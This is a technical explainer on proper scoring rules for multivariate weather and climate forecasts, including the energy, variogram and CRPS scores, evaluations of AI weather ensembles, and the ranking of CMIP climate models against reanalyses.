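The energy score is strictly proper, so a forecast with the wrong dependence between variables has a worse expected score than the true distribution, but the difference may be small. Pinson and Tastu (2013) calculated this difference for normal distributions in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*. When two variables are perfectly correlated and a forecast has the right means and variances but treats them as independent, its expected energy score is only 7.4% worse than that of the true distribution. The difference grows with the number of variables but stays below 15%. In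 a more realistic case, where the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.4, it is under 2%.

A forecast with the perfect correlation but 0.39 standard deviations too warm at both sites would also score 7.4% worse. If daily maxima have a standard deviation of 4°C, ignoring the dependence altogether worsens the score no more than a bias of about 1.5°C. Pinson and Tastu add that overstating a correlation worsens the score more than understating it, which gives forecasters little reason to move away from assuming independence. They conjecture that the energy score may hardly distinguish forecasts that differ only in dependence.

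Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated the experiment and found the same small percentages. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the energy score worsened by 5% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only means and covariances, by about 175%. They argue that a score should be judged by whether the difference it gives between two forecasts is large relative to the noise, which the Diebold–Mariano test measures, rather than by the percentage change.

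On that test the energy score did nearly as well as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal data particularly well. With a true correlation of 0 and 512 forecasts, the energy score's test statistic reached about 4, twice the usual threshold, at forecast correlations of 0.4 and −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score reached that value at 0.4 and −0.4. Ziel and Berk also tried a score of their own, which multiplies the CRPS by an energy score computed on ranks. Its percentage change was 12%, more than twice that of the energy score, but its test statistics were lower.

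The percentages are arbitrary. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is the logarithmic score of a normal distribution with a constant left out, and restoring the constant would cut the 175% to less than 40% without affecting any comparison between forecasts. The energy score also contains a large irreducible part, like the one that made simulations A and B look similar in mean CRPS.

Ziel and Berk tested the score under favourable conditions, with only two variables and 16,384 members per forecast. A weather centre has about fifty members for thousands of grid cells. Pinson and Tastu mention a wind power study with 645 dimensions in which scoring a year of hourly forecasts took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores, with only ten members per forecast.

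Testing one fault at a time also doesn't show how the score weighs different faults against each other. In the perfectly correlated case, a forecast that has the right dependence but is half a standard deviation too warm scores 12% worse than the truth. The energy score therefore ranks it below the forecast with no dependence, and no amount of data would change that order. An electricity supplier who can correct a constant bias would prefer the opposite ranking.

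### The variogram score

Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed a score in 2015 that concentrates on dependence. It compares the gaps between pairs of places:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )²

The sum runs over all pairs i and j, the weights wᵢⱼ are zero or positive, and p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. The name comes from the variogram, which geostatisticians use to describe how quickly values diverge with distance. Evaluators often give nearby pairs more weight, because distant pairs are only weakly dependent and add mostly noise.

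In the two-site example with p = 1, the true gap is always 0 and the independent simulation has an average gap of 1, so the simulation scores 1 per pair every day and the true distribution scores 0.

The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it uses only the average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ. Several kinds of wrong forecast therefore score as well as the truth:

- A forecast that is 10°C too warm everywhere has all the right gaps.
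- A forecast that makes a summit 5°C warmer than the valley, when it is really 5°C colder, has a gap of the right size in the wrong direction.
- For normal distributions, a standard deviation of 2 with a correlation of 0.9 gives the same gaps as a standard deviation of 1 with a correlation of 0.6, so an error in spread can hide an error in correlation.

Studies disagree on whether the variogram score is better than the energy score. In Ziel and Berk's test with a true correlation of 0, the variogram score needed a forecast correlation of 0.6 to match the energy score's result at 0.4, though it did better when the true correlation was high. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, found the variogram score with p = 0.5 better than the energy score. They fitted eight models to sets of eight exchange rates, interest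 rates or commodity indices, used each model in turn to generate the "true" outcomes, and measured how well each score identified that model. The choice of p may explain part of the disagreement, because Ziel and Berk used p = 1, which also did worse than p = 0.5 in the financial study. A higher p gives large gaps more influence, so a few extreme days can dominate the result.

### Scoring the quantities people use

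An evaluator can also reduce each map to a single number of practical interest and score that number with the CRPS. *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two principles that justify this.

1. **Transformation.** Choose a function that turns a map into a number, such as the average over a region. Apply it to every ensemble member and to the observation, then use a proper score. The result is proper, because the true distribution of maps gives the true distribution of averages.
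2. **Aggregation.** A weighted sum of proper scores is proper if no weight is negative, because the true distribution gives every term its best expected value.

The same reasoning applies to free-running simulations, where the Cramér distance between the distributions of simulated and observed regional averages is k-proper. The variogram score is proper under both the transformation and summation rules, because it is a weighted sum of squared errors in transformed differences between pairs of values. The threshold-weighted CRPS is also a proper score applied to transformed values.

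Pic and colleagues suggest scoring total rainfall over a river basin for flood risk, regional minimum and maximum temperatures for crops, and the share of grid cells above a threshold for warnings. Each score ignores any information that its summary of the forecast discards. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong cell of a region, the regional average is still right, so the forecast is not penalized twice for one misplaced storm. A forecast with absurd values that average out correctly would also avoid a penalty, so the cell-by-cell score is still necessary.

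One test of the approach used 1,045 forecasts of wind speed over central Europe, five days ahead, on a grid of about 25 km. The forecasts came from an 11-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and the ERA5 reanalysis served as the truth. Statistical correction of the distribution in each grid cell gave 11 evenly spaced quantiles, which then had to be assigned to the ensemble members. Ensemble copula coupling ranks the members in each cell as the original ensemble did. The Schaake shuffle takes the ranking from randomly chosen past dates in the reanalysis. The two resulting forecasts have the same 11 values in every cell and differ only in how the values combine into maps.

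| Score | Better forecast |
|---|---|
| CRPS, cell by cell | Tie |
| CRPS of averages over 3 × 3 cells | Schaake shuffle |
| Energy score over 3 × 3 cells | Schaake shuffle |
| Energy score over the whole region | Ensemble copula coupling |
| Variogram score over all pairs | Ensemble copula coupling |
| Squared error in the share of 3 × 3 cells above a threshold | Tie |

The Schaake shuffle apparently gives better local patterns and ensemble copula coupling better large-scale ones, so the choice depends on whether a user needs the wind over one district or the whole region. The local advantage may partly reflect the test, because the Schaake shuffle takes its patterns from the same reanalysis used as the truth.

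The tie in the last row shows that aggregating alone is not enough. The squared error uses only the expected share of cells above the threshold, which is the average of each cell's probability and does not depend on how the cells vary together. In the two-site example, the average has an expected value of 0 in both the truth and the simulation, so a squared error would also miss the fault. The CRPS detects it because it compares the whole distribution of the average.

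The energy score is also more sensitive when it is computed over small regions. In a simulated experiment with 500 observations on a 20 × 20 grid, Pic and colleagues compared forecasts that had the correct distribution in every cell but the wrong dependence between cells. The energy score for all 400 cells did not significantly distinguish the truth from forecasts whose maps were too rough or too smooth. The sum of energy scores over small patches did distinguish them, at every patch size tested. In the true maps, cells 15 apart have a correlation below 1%, so comparing them adds noise and almost no information.

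Dividing the task also helps in training. *EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that turns coarse climate simulations into detailed daily maps of temperature, rain, sunshine and wind over central Europe. Each day has 128 × 128 cells per variable, or 65,536 values in all. The model first generates a map of 8 × 8 cells per variable and then doubles the resolution four times. The researchers train each step separately with the energy score. The method needs about a tenth of the computing of comparable machine-learning approaches.

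## Scoring weather forecasts date by date

A weather forecast is for a particular date, whereas a climate simulation only has to reproduce the statistics of the weather. An evaluator who pools the forecasts for many dates loses the information about which forecast was for which date.

Suppose the temperature at some place is 10°C on half of all days and 20°C on the other half, in no regular order. One forecaster is always right, another gives each temperature a 50% chance every day, and a third always predicts the wrong one. Over a year, all three put half their probability on 10°C and half on 20°C, which exactly matches the recorded frequencies.

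| Forecast | Pooled Cramér distance (°C) | Mean CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 |
| "10 or 20, even odds" | 0 | 2.5 |
| Always reversed | 0 | 10 |

The even-odds forecast is 5°C from the observation on average. Subtracting half the average gap between two draws from it, which is 2.5°C, gives a CRPS of 2.5°C. The pooled distance is the same for the perfect forecaster and the one who is wrong every day.

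Pooling can still reveal some faults. If a forecaster gives the right probabilities on every date, the average of the forecast distributions matches the long-run record, so a large pooled distance over many dates shows that some of the probabilities were wrong.

### Skill relative to a reference

A mean CRPS of 2.5°C would be poor on a tropical island, where the temperature hardly changes, and might be good for a continental winter two weeks ahead. Meteorologists therefore compare it with the score of a simple reference forecast on the same dates:

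skill score = 1 − (mean CRPS of the forecast) / (mean CRPS of the reference)

Lima and colleagues use this formula with climatology, the long-term statistics for the place and season, as the reference. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as good as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. With the even-odds forecast as the reference, the three forecasters score 1, 0 and −3. The skill score ranks forecasters in the same order as the mean CRPS if they are all scored on the same dates against the same reference.

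A poor reference makes a forecast look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator pools two sites where temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3°C, but the mean is 10°C at one site and 25°C at the other. The pooled climatology has a mean CRPS of 4.60°C. A forecast that only repeats each site's own climatology has a mean CRPS of 1.69°C, which gives it a skill score of 0.63 against the pooled climatology. In *Ensemble Verification II*, a set of training slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Leutbecher (2024) warns about this false skill, which also appears when the reference ignores the seasons.

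Google Research's public benchmark, *WeatherBench 2*, uses a more careful reference, a 30-member ensemble in which each year from 1990 to 2019 is one member. It does not correct for climate change over those years, so its temperature reference is probably a little cold for recent dates and a little too easy to beat.

ECMWF tracks its own progress against a different kind of reference. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report the CRPS of its physical ensemble five days ahead in the northern extratropics, relative to forecasts from the ERA5 reanalysis system, which they widened into normal distributions. The ERA5 system does not change from year to year, and an unusually predictable winter helps both forecasts, so a rising skill score mostly reflects improvements to the ensemble.

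### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Two forecasters can have the same mean CRPS for different reasons. One may have probabilities that are right but vague, and the other may distinguish warm days from cold ones very well but always be 2°C too warm. The second forecaster's fault is much easier to correct. Meteorologists separate the two kinds of fault by splitting the mean score:

mean CRPS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

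Uncertainty is the part of the mean CRPS that a forecaster cannot change. It equals the score of someone who forecasts the record's overall distribution every day. Reliability is the penalty for probabilities that do not match how often events occur, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the reward for telling one date from another. Allan Murphy published a split of this kind for the Brier score in 1973, and Hans Hersbach published one for the CRPS of an ensemble in 2000.

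Hersbach's method sorts the members on each date and examines the gaps between neighbours. In a 52-member ensemble, the forecast probability of a value below the gap between the 13th and 14th members is 13/52, or 25%. If the ensemble is reliable, the observation should fall below that gap about a quarter of the time. The method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the observed frequency, multiplies it by the average width of the gap, and adds the results over all gaps to get the reliability term. It treats the space beyond the lowest and highest members similarly. The resolution is the part of the score that the reliability and uncertainty terms don't explain.

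Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, point out that this leftover, the resolution, can be negative, although no forecast should be less informative than one that is the same every day. For the reversed forecaster, Hersbach's formula gives a reliability of 5°C. Since the uncertainty is 2.5°C and the total is 10°C, the resolution is −2.5°C.

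A more principled approach is to recalibrate the forecasts and measure how much they improve. The evaluator groups the dates that have the same forecast and replaces that forecast with the distribution of what happened on those dates. The resulting improvement in CRPS is the reliability term, and the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat climatology is the resolution. But real ensemble forecasts almost never repeat exactly, so each date forms its own group, the recalibrated forecast is the observation itself, and the method attributes the entire CRPS to poor reliability.

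Arnold and colleagues solve this with isotonic regression, which Biegert and colleagues used to convert single-valued forecasts. The method requires that a higher forecast never lead to a lower recalibrated one, where a higher forecast is one that gives at least as much probability to exceeding every threshold. This rule lets the method combine information from dates with similar forecasts without requiring the evaluator to choose bins, and neither reliability nor resolution can be negative.

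| Forecast | Reliability (Hersbach) | Resolution (Hersbach) | Reliability (isotonic) | Resolution (isotonic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Even odds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reversed | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The isotonic method gives the reversed forecaster no credit for resolution. This is debatable, since anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and be right every day. Arnold and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that practitioners routinely dismiss such reversals as artifacts, which is sensible for real weather forecasts.

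Arnold and colleagues applied Hersbach's method and the isotonic method to ECMWF's 52-member forecasts of daily rainfall at Frankfurt Airport one day ahead. The mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty 1.21 mm, which gives a skill score of 0.38. The part of the CRPS due to poor reliability was only 0.08 mm by Hersbach's method but 0.34 mm by the isotonic method. By the isotonic estimate, a good statistical correction could reduce the mean CRPS by almost half. This is somewhat optimistic, because the method recalibrates the forecasts with the same observations used to score them. Across four European cities, several correction methods did improve the CRPS considerably. Forecasts further ahead scored worse, mainly because they lost resolution.

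The isotonic method fails in the same way as exact recalibration when too few pairs of forecasts are comparable. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither counts as higher. Arnold and colleagues therefore ignore the far tails, where most crossings occur, as long as this changes the mean CRPS by less than a thousandth. The computing time also grows with the square of the number of forecasts, so they still consider a modified version of Hersbach's method workable for very large data sets.

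Leutbecher warns that although the mean CRPS for a year is the weighted average of the seasonal means, its components do not combine in this way. If an evaluator pools summer and winter, the uncertainty component includes the difference between the seasons, and a forecast gets credit for resolution merely because it predicts warmer weather in July.

### Benchmarks and operational ensembles

WeatherBench 2 covers global forecasts from one to 15 days ahead. Its probabilistic scorecards for 2020 show the CRPS of each ensemble relative to ECMWF's physical ensemble. According to the paper *WeatherBench 2* (2023), the machine-learning models of 2021 did not come close to matching physical models, and progress became much faster in early 2022. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* now ranks AI and physical models live and updates their scores daily. An advantage of live scoring is that developers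 cannot have trained their models on the weather being forecast.

ECMWF runs a physical and an AI ensemble side by side, both forecasting 15 days ahead. The grid spacing is about 9 km for the physical ensemble and about 30 km for the AI ensemble, AIFS ENS. Lang and colleagues compared a research version of the AI ensemble with the physical one over February to September 2024. The AI ensemble scored 5–20% better for most variables above the surface, such as the height of the 500 hPa pressure level and wind at 250 hPa, but often worse at 100 hPa and above. Its rainfall forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse towards the end of the forecast.

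AIFS ENS became operational on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% for many measures, including surface temperature, and Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, later reported gains of up to 25% for variables above the surface. Haiden and Chevallier give a smaller figure, 5–15%, as the usual reduction in medium-range errors for ECMWF's AI forecasts, including its single-valued one. For rainfall they give about 10%, equivalent to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead at the same quality. By comparison, ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade of its physical model improved extratropical scores by several percent, the largest gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores from one upgrade since 2011.

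Google DeepMind's GenCast was the first AI ensemble to clearly outperform ECMWF's physical one. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, compared it with its successor, FGN, on forecasts for 2023. They used 56 members and scored both models against the starting states of ECMWF's operational forecasts. FGN had a better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average and at most 18%. Google released FGN as WeatherNext 2 in November 2025 (*WeatherNext 2*, 2025). It tells developers the improvement is around 10–20%, but the paper's average is the better guide because its score, period and reference are defined. WeatherNext 3 followed in 2026. Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026) reports the company's claim that its rain forecasts are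 up to 50% more accurate a day or more ahead, but this is a maximum gain in accuracy and can't be compared with an average gain in CRPS.

China's weather service has also developed an AI ensemble, Fengqing, which passed its review for operational use in October 2026. Zhao (2026), in *"Fengqing" AI Global Ensemble Forecast System Passes Review*, reports tests on data from January 2025 to August 2026. The ensemble mean gave useful forecasts of the 500 hPa height up to 11.0 days ahead, and Fengqing did better than ECMWF's physical and AI ensembles on some measures. Zhao lists the CRPS among the measures with good results but does not give its value or the reference data. The 11.0-day result is for the ensemble mean and does not measure the quality of the probabilities.

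| Ensemble | Compared with | Variables and lead times | Reference data | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS, research version | ECMWF physical ensemble | Most variables above the surface, to 15 days | ECMWF analyses and weather balloons, February–September 2024 | 5–20% |
| AIFS ENS, operational | ECMWF physical ensemble | Variables above the surface, to 15 days | ECMWF analyses and weather balloons | Up to 25% |
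| FGN (WeatherNext 2) | GenCast | Surface and upper-air variables, to 15 days | Starting states of ECMWF forecasts, 2023 | 6.5% on average, up to 18% |
| Fengqing V1.0 | ECMWF physical and AI ensembles | Not specified for the CRPS | Not specified | No figure |

The rows of the table do not form a ranking, because they use different comparison forecasts, years and reference data. In the table, an analysis is a forecasting centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given time, made by combining observations with a short forecast.

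Beating climatology is difficult beyond two weeks. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, ranks entries by a skill score based on the ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for a few ordered categories. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* describes a reference climatology built from 20 years of data from within four days of the target date, which avoids most false skill. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* reports that a team led by Microsoft and several universities came first for both forecast weeks in the December–February period, and that six other teams also beat climatology.

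ECMWF's AI model for this range started experimental real-time forecasts in late 2026. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the model matches the probabilistic skill of the physical ensemble from week 2 to week 6, with much smaller systematic errors. The developers tested it on 2007–2011, which they had kept out of the training data. They needed several years because much of the skill at this range comes from events that happen only a few times a year.

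### The score as a training target

ECMWF and Google DeepMind also use the CRPS to train their models. Lang and colleagues describe the procedure for AIFS, which in outline works as follows:

1. Start two or four copies of the neural network from the same past state of the atmosphere, and give each copy different random numbers.
2. Let each copy forecast the weather six hours ahead.
3. In every grid cell, compute the CRPS of this small ensemble against the reanalysis, then take a weighted average over cells and variables.
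4. Adjust the network to reduce that average, and repeat hundreds of thousands of times.

In later stages, the network continues from its own forecasts for up to 72 hours. The fair and almost fair versions of the score make it possible to train with so few members.

The loss is lower when the ensemble members are closer to the observed weather and when they differ more from one another. On average, it is lowest when the members are random draws from the distribution of weather that could follow.

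Earlier AI models learned to minimize squared error, which encourages blurred forecasts. If a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two grid cells, with equal chance, and leave the other dry, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5 mm in each cell.

| Forecast | Squared error per cell (mm²) | CRPS per cell (mm) | CRPS of the two-cell total (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm always in the west | 50 | 5 | 0 |
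| 5 mm in both cells | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Half the members west, half east | 25 (ensemble mean) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Half the members in both cells, half in neither | 25 (ensemble mean) | 2.5 | 5 |

Because of the double penalty, a model that must give one value per cell gets the lowest squared error by forecasting 5 mm in both cells, even though that outcome cannot happen. The position of each storm is less certain further ahead, so the forecast map becomes smoother. The CRPS instead favours an ensemble whose members each put the rain in one cell or the other. Lang and colleagues found that wind maps from their model trained on squared error lost small-scale detail over ten days, while single members of their CRPS-trained ensemble kept a realistic amount.

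The last two rows show that scoring each grid cell separately doesn't test how rainfall in one cell relates to rainfall in another. Both ensembles give every cell an even chance of 0 or 10 mm, so they have the same CRPS per cell. But in the last ensemble, storms cover both cells or neither, so a river basin gets 0 or 20 mm of water when the true total is always 10 mm.

FGN nevertheless learned realistic patterns. Alet and colleagues scored averages and maximums over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, which FGN had never trained on, and found its CRPS 8.7% and 7.5% better than GenCast's, respectively. They conjecture, without claiming a guarantee, that this is because of how randomness enters the network. All the variation in a six-hour step, over about 87 million output values, comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe at once, so the easiest way to get every cell's distribution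 right may be to learn how the cells vary together. They also report that some humidity maps showed a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh. One training run produced unstable forecasts, which they found by checking how the variation was distributed over large and small scales. They replaced that network with a newly trained one.

ECMWF's *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* changes the loss instead. It first tests the problem on sine waves with random phases. An eight-member ensemble gets the same fair CRPS whatever the wavelength of its waves, because at any single point all such waves have the same distribution. The new loss scores a smoothed version of each map, then separately scores the detail that the smoothing removed. It is lowest at the correct wavelength. In the storm example, the smoothed value is the two-cell average,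 and scoring it penalizes the ensemble with storms in both cells or neither.

They then trained the AI ensemble with the old loss and with the new one, and compared daily forecasts for 2019. The two versions had almost identical CRPS, but the one trained with the old loss had too much small-scale variation, which appeared as wiggly contour lines on pressure maps. ECMWF adopted the multi-scale loss in the second version of AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026.

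### When a model is trained on the score that judges it

The 2019 comparison shows why a good CRPS is weaker evidence of a model's quality if the model was trained on the CRPS. Training directly reduces only the faults that the score detects. Bröcker and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear how much established forecast evaluation methods need to change for AI models.

A strictly proper score limits the unfair advantage that a model can gain by training on it. A model trained on the squared error does better by giving a blurred forecast that matches no possible weather, whereas a model trained on the CRPS does best by giving the true probabilities in every cell. The CRPS-trained model can still gain an unfair advantage through features that the score ignores, such as spatial patterns, and through peculiarities of the reference data. The weights given to different variables also matter. Lang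 and colleagues attribute the AI ensemble's poor results in the upper atmosphere to the low weight of those levels in its loss.

Even within a single cell, a forecast can have a better CRPS without improving in every property. Lang and colleagues found that the AI ensemble's spread was too large outside the tropics. For the 500 hPa height, its spread matched its errors less well than the physical ensemble's did, although its CRPS was better. This is probably because the AI ensemble started from the physical ensemble's perturbed initial states, which are too far apart for a model with smaller errors.

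The size of the gain also depends on the forecast used for comparison. Training removes systematic errors from an AI model, while a raw physical forecast still contains them. A forecasting service could remove many of them by statistical correction. Lang and colleagues tested this for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, with eight members and weekly starts from 2018 to 2022. When they measured each model's forecasts relative to its own long-term average, much of the AI ensemble's advantage disappeared. It was still clearly better for many variables two to three weeks ahead and about equal after that.

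*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) compares single-valued forecasts by their mean CRPS after isotonic recalibration, so the choice of training loss does not matter as long as the order of the forecast values is unchanged. The recalibrated score is never worse than the score of climatology, which is the uncertainty term. On the WeatherBench 2 data, the AI model GraphCast still beat ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. The physical model's recalibrated score was very close to the actual mean CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble.

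The most convincing tests use quantities that were not used in training. FGN forecast the paths of tropical cyclones about a day further ahead than GenCast with the same accuracy. Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's AI forecasts place tropical cyclones much more accurately than its physical forecasts, but generally make larger errors in intensity because the simulated storms are too weak. A coastal authority needs to know both position and intensity, and a CRPS averaged over the whole globe would hide this difference in accuracy.

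### Reanalysis or weather stations

AI weather models are often tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. In WeatherBench 2, Google Research scores operational models against ECMWF's analysis and all others against ERA5, so each forecast is compared with the dataset it started from. This avoids penalizing a forecast for differences between the two reconstructions of the atmosphere, but competing models are then scored against slightly different data. GenCast's developers followed the same practice. Alet and colleagues later scored GenCast and the physical ensemble against the same operational data for 2023 and found that GenCast's advantage remained.

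Scores against weather stations and balloons sometimes lead to a different conclusion than scores against analyses. Lang and colleagues trained versions of their model with grids of about 1 degree and about 0.25 degrees. For wind and temperature at 850 hPa, the finer version seemed worse than the coarse one against analyses but much better against observations. Lang and Magnusson found that at short lead times the AI ensemble could seem worse than the physical one against ECMWF's analyses but not against stations and balloons. An analysis contains a short forecast from the physical model, so it shares some of that model's errors, which probably favours the physical ensemble in the first days.

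Lang and Magnusson compared the physical ensemble and AIFS ENS with station observations. The physical ensemble forecast 10-metre wind speed better, and AIFS ENS forecast 2-metre temperature better at every lead time. However, ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, whose assessment Haiden and Chevallier reproduce, noted an advantage for ECMWF's AI forecasts in 10-metre wind, especially over Europe and flat terrain. The result for wind therefore seems to depend on the region and on which AI forecasts are tested.

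Station data have drawbacks too, because observation errors make a perfectly reliable ensemble look too narrow. Leutbecher corrects for this by adding random errors, as large as typical observation errors, to the members before scoring, so that members and observations differ from the true state in the same way. This works only if the evaluator knows how large the observation errors are. A score from stations alone also mainly reflects the regions with many stations. When analyses and stations rank two models differently, the difference between the models is too uncertain to report as a single percentage.

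## Ranking climate simulations

To rank free-running climate simulations by their distributions, evaluators have to decide which places and days to combine into one distribution, whether to correct a model's average error first, and which data set to treat as the truth. Each decision can change which model ranks highest.

### Fifteen models and two reanalyses

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues ranked fifteen CMIP3 models in the 2013 paper that defined k-propriety. They took one run of each model, chosen at random if an institute had supplied several, and found the highest temperature of each year from 1961 to 1990 in each of 154 grid boxes over Europe. They did the same for two reanalyses, ERA-40 from ECMWF and NCEP-1 from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. In each box they calculated the Cramér distance between the model's thirty values and those of each reanalysis, and averaged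 the distances over the boxes.

Three models met the benchmark of being about as close to the reanalyses as the reanalyses were to each other. They were ECHAM5/MPI-OM from Germany, GFDL-CM2.1 from the United States and MRI-CGCM2.3.2 from Japan. The Japanese model ran on a coarser grid than the reanalyses, so a fine grid was not necessary for a good result.

The reanalyses must have disagreed quite a lot to be as far apart as a good model is from either. Sampling alone puts even a flawless model at a Cramér distance of about 0.038σ from each of them, where σ is the standard deviation of the annual maxima, but it explains little of the distance between two reanalyses of the same years. They probably differed by the equivalent of a 0.37σ shift in the mean, or about 0.7°C if σ is 2°C. The disagreement was greatest near coasts, particularly around the Mediterranean and on the eastern shore of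 the Baltic.

Ranking the models by the squared difference between simulated and observed means gave a similar order. Comparing whole distributions therefore changed the ranking little, as expected from a distance that reacts mostly to errors in the mean.

A plain average over boxes gives each box the same weight regardless of its area. A box at 70°N covers about 40% of the area of a box at 35°N, so northern Scandinavia counts for more per square kilometre than Greece. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues leave open how best to average. Later studies often weight boxes by area.

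### Two references, two verdicts on CMIP6

*Evaluation of CMIP5 and CMIP6 simulations of historical surface air temperature extremes* (Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the Cramér distance to compare two generations of climate models on the highest and lowest temperature of each month over Europe and North America. The references included the ERA5 reanalysis and HadEX2, a gridded data set of extremes built from weather stations. More CMIP6 than CMIP5 models appeared at the top of the ranking against ERA5, but the two generations performed about equally well against HadEX2.

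Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and colleagues (2021) add in a later summary, *Evaluating temperature extremes in CMIP6 simulations using statistically proper evaluation methods*, that the models generally agreed better with ERA5 than with HadEX2. Both findings most likely arise because the two data sets define a monthly maximum differently. HadEX2's makers find the maximum at each station, then average over nearby stations. A model or a reanalysis gives one temperature per day for a whole grid cell, and the evaluator takes the highest of these. The table shows the difference for an invented three-day month with two stations in one cell.

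| Day | Station 1 (°C) | Station 2 (°C) | Cell average (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 33 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 34 | 30 | 32 |
| 3 | 31 | 32 | 31.5 |
| Highest | 34 | 33 | 32 |

The average of the two station maxima is 33.5°C, but the highest cell average is 32°C. The average of the station maxima can never be lower than the highest cell average, and it can be higher because the stations may have their hottest days on different dates. Similarly, the average of the station minima can never be higher than the lowest cell average. A perfect simulation of cell averages would therefore seem to have maxima that are too low and minima that are too high when compared with HadEX2.

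Such an offset can hide a real improvement. Suppose monthly maxima have a standard deviation of 2°C, and the second reference is 1°C warmer than the cell averages that the models simulate. Two older models have biases of +1 and −1°C, and two newer ones have biases of +0.5 and −0.5°C.

| Model | Distance from cell averages (°C) | Distance from the warmer reference (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Older, 1°C too warm | 0.14 | 0 |
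| Older, 1°C too cold | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Newer, 0.5°C too warm | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Newer, 0.5°C too cold | 0.035 | 0.31 |

Against the first reference, the older models' average distance is four times that of the newer models. Against the second, it is 1.6 times as large, and an older model ranks first with a perfect score. Both generations also have a larger average distance against the second reference than against the first, as they did in the real comparison.

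This explanation also fits a result in *Evaluation of CMIP6 simulations of temperature extremes using proper evaluation methods* (Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and Haugen, 2020), where several models came as close to HadEX2 as a reanalysis did. A reanalysis contains the real hot and cold months, so it should be much closer to HadEX2 than a free-running model is, unless it also differs systematically from HadEX2.

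Other causes may contribute. ERA5 may share errors with climate models that use similar approximations, so a model that agrees more closely with ERA5 is not necessarily closer to the real atmosphere. HadEX2 depends on which stations contributed data and how its makers filled the gaps between them. *Systematic investigation of gridding-related scaling effects on annual statistics of daily temperature* uses station data from south-east Australia for 1951–2013 to examine three such choices: grid resolution, interpolation method and the order of the two steps in the example.

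The ranking of models also varied with the region, the season, and whether the evaluators looked at maxima or minima. It hardly changed with the resolution of the comparison grid, but the choice of reference data had a larger effect.

### Pooling places and days

HadEX2 and ERA5 give different temperatures for the same cell. Virdee and colleagues studied a separate question, how many cells and days to put into one distribution. They used daily maximum temperatures from 1980 to 2014 in eleven regions, most of them 30 degrees across. They compared one run from each of five CMIP6 models often used in climate impact studies with the W5E5 reanalysis, using the Hellinger, Wasserstein and Cramér distances. They also treated a second reanalysis, MERRA2, as if it were a model.

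They pooled the data in several ways. One was to start with the cell at the centre of a region and add neighbouring cells step by step until the distribution covered the whole region. Another was to divide the region into equal blocks, calculate the distance within each block and average the results, then repeat this with larger blocks. They did the same with stretches of time.

Adding neighbours sometimes made the distance larger. In southern South America, it began to rise for some models once the area was 5 to 10 degrees across, mainly because those models, especially IPSL-CM6A-LR from France, performed very differently over land and ocean. When Virdee and colleagues started separately from a land point and an ocean point, the distances mostly fell smoothly. Around the Mediterranean, the distance began to rise for several models at 10 to 15 degrees.

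With equal blocks, the distance fell for every model as the blocks grew. For most models the Wasserstein and Cramér distances levelled off at 10 to 15 degrees, while the Hellinger distance kept falling. Virdee and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that the blocks contain enough data to represent the climate, and warn against drawing conclusions from a model at finer scales than it can be tested at.

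Part of the fall in the Cramér distance is due to sampling. For a single day in a single cell, the distance is the absolute difference between two temperatures, so even a perfect free-running model has an average distance of 1.13σ. With 100 independent days, the average is 0.011σ. MERRA2 does much better at small scales because it and W5E5 both describe the weather that actually occurred.

The other part of the decrease is arithmetic and would remain with unlimited data. When equal blocks are merged, the gap between the two pooled CDFs at any threshold is the average of the gaps in the separate blocks, so errors of opposite sign cancel. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so merging cannot raise the average Cramér distance. A distance that falls as the blocks grow is therefore not evidence by itself that the model is better at large scales.

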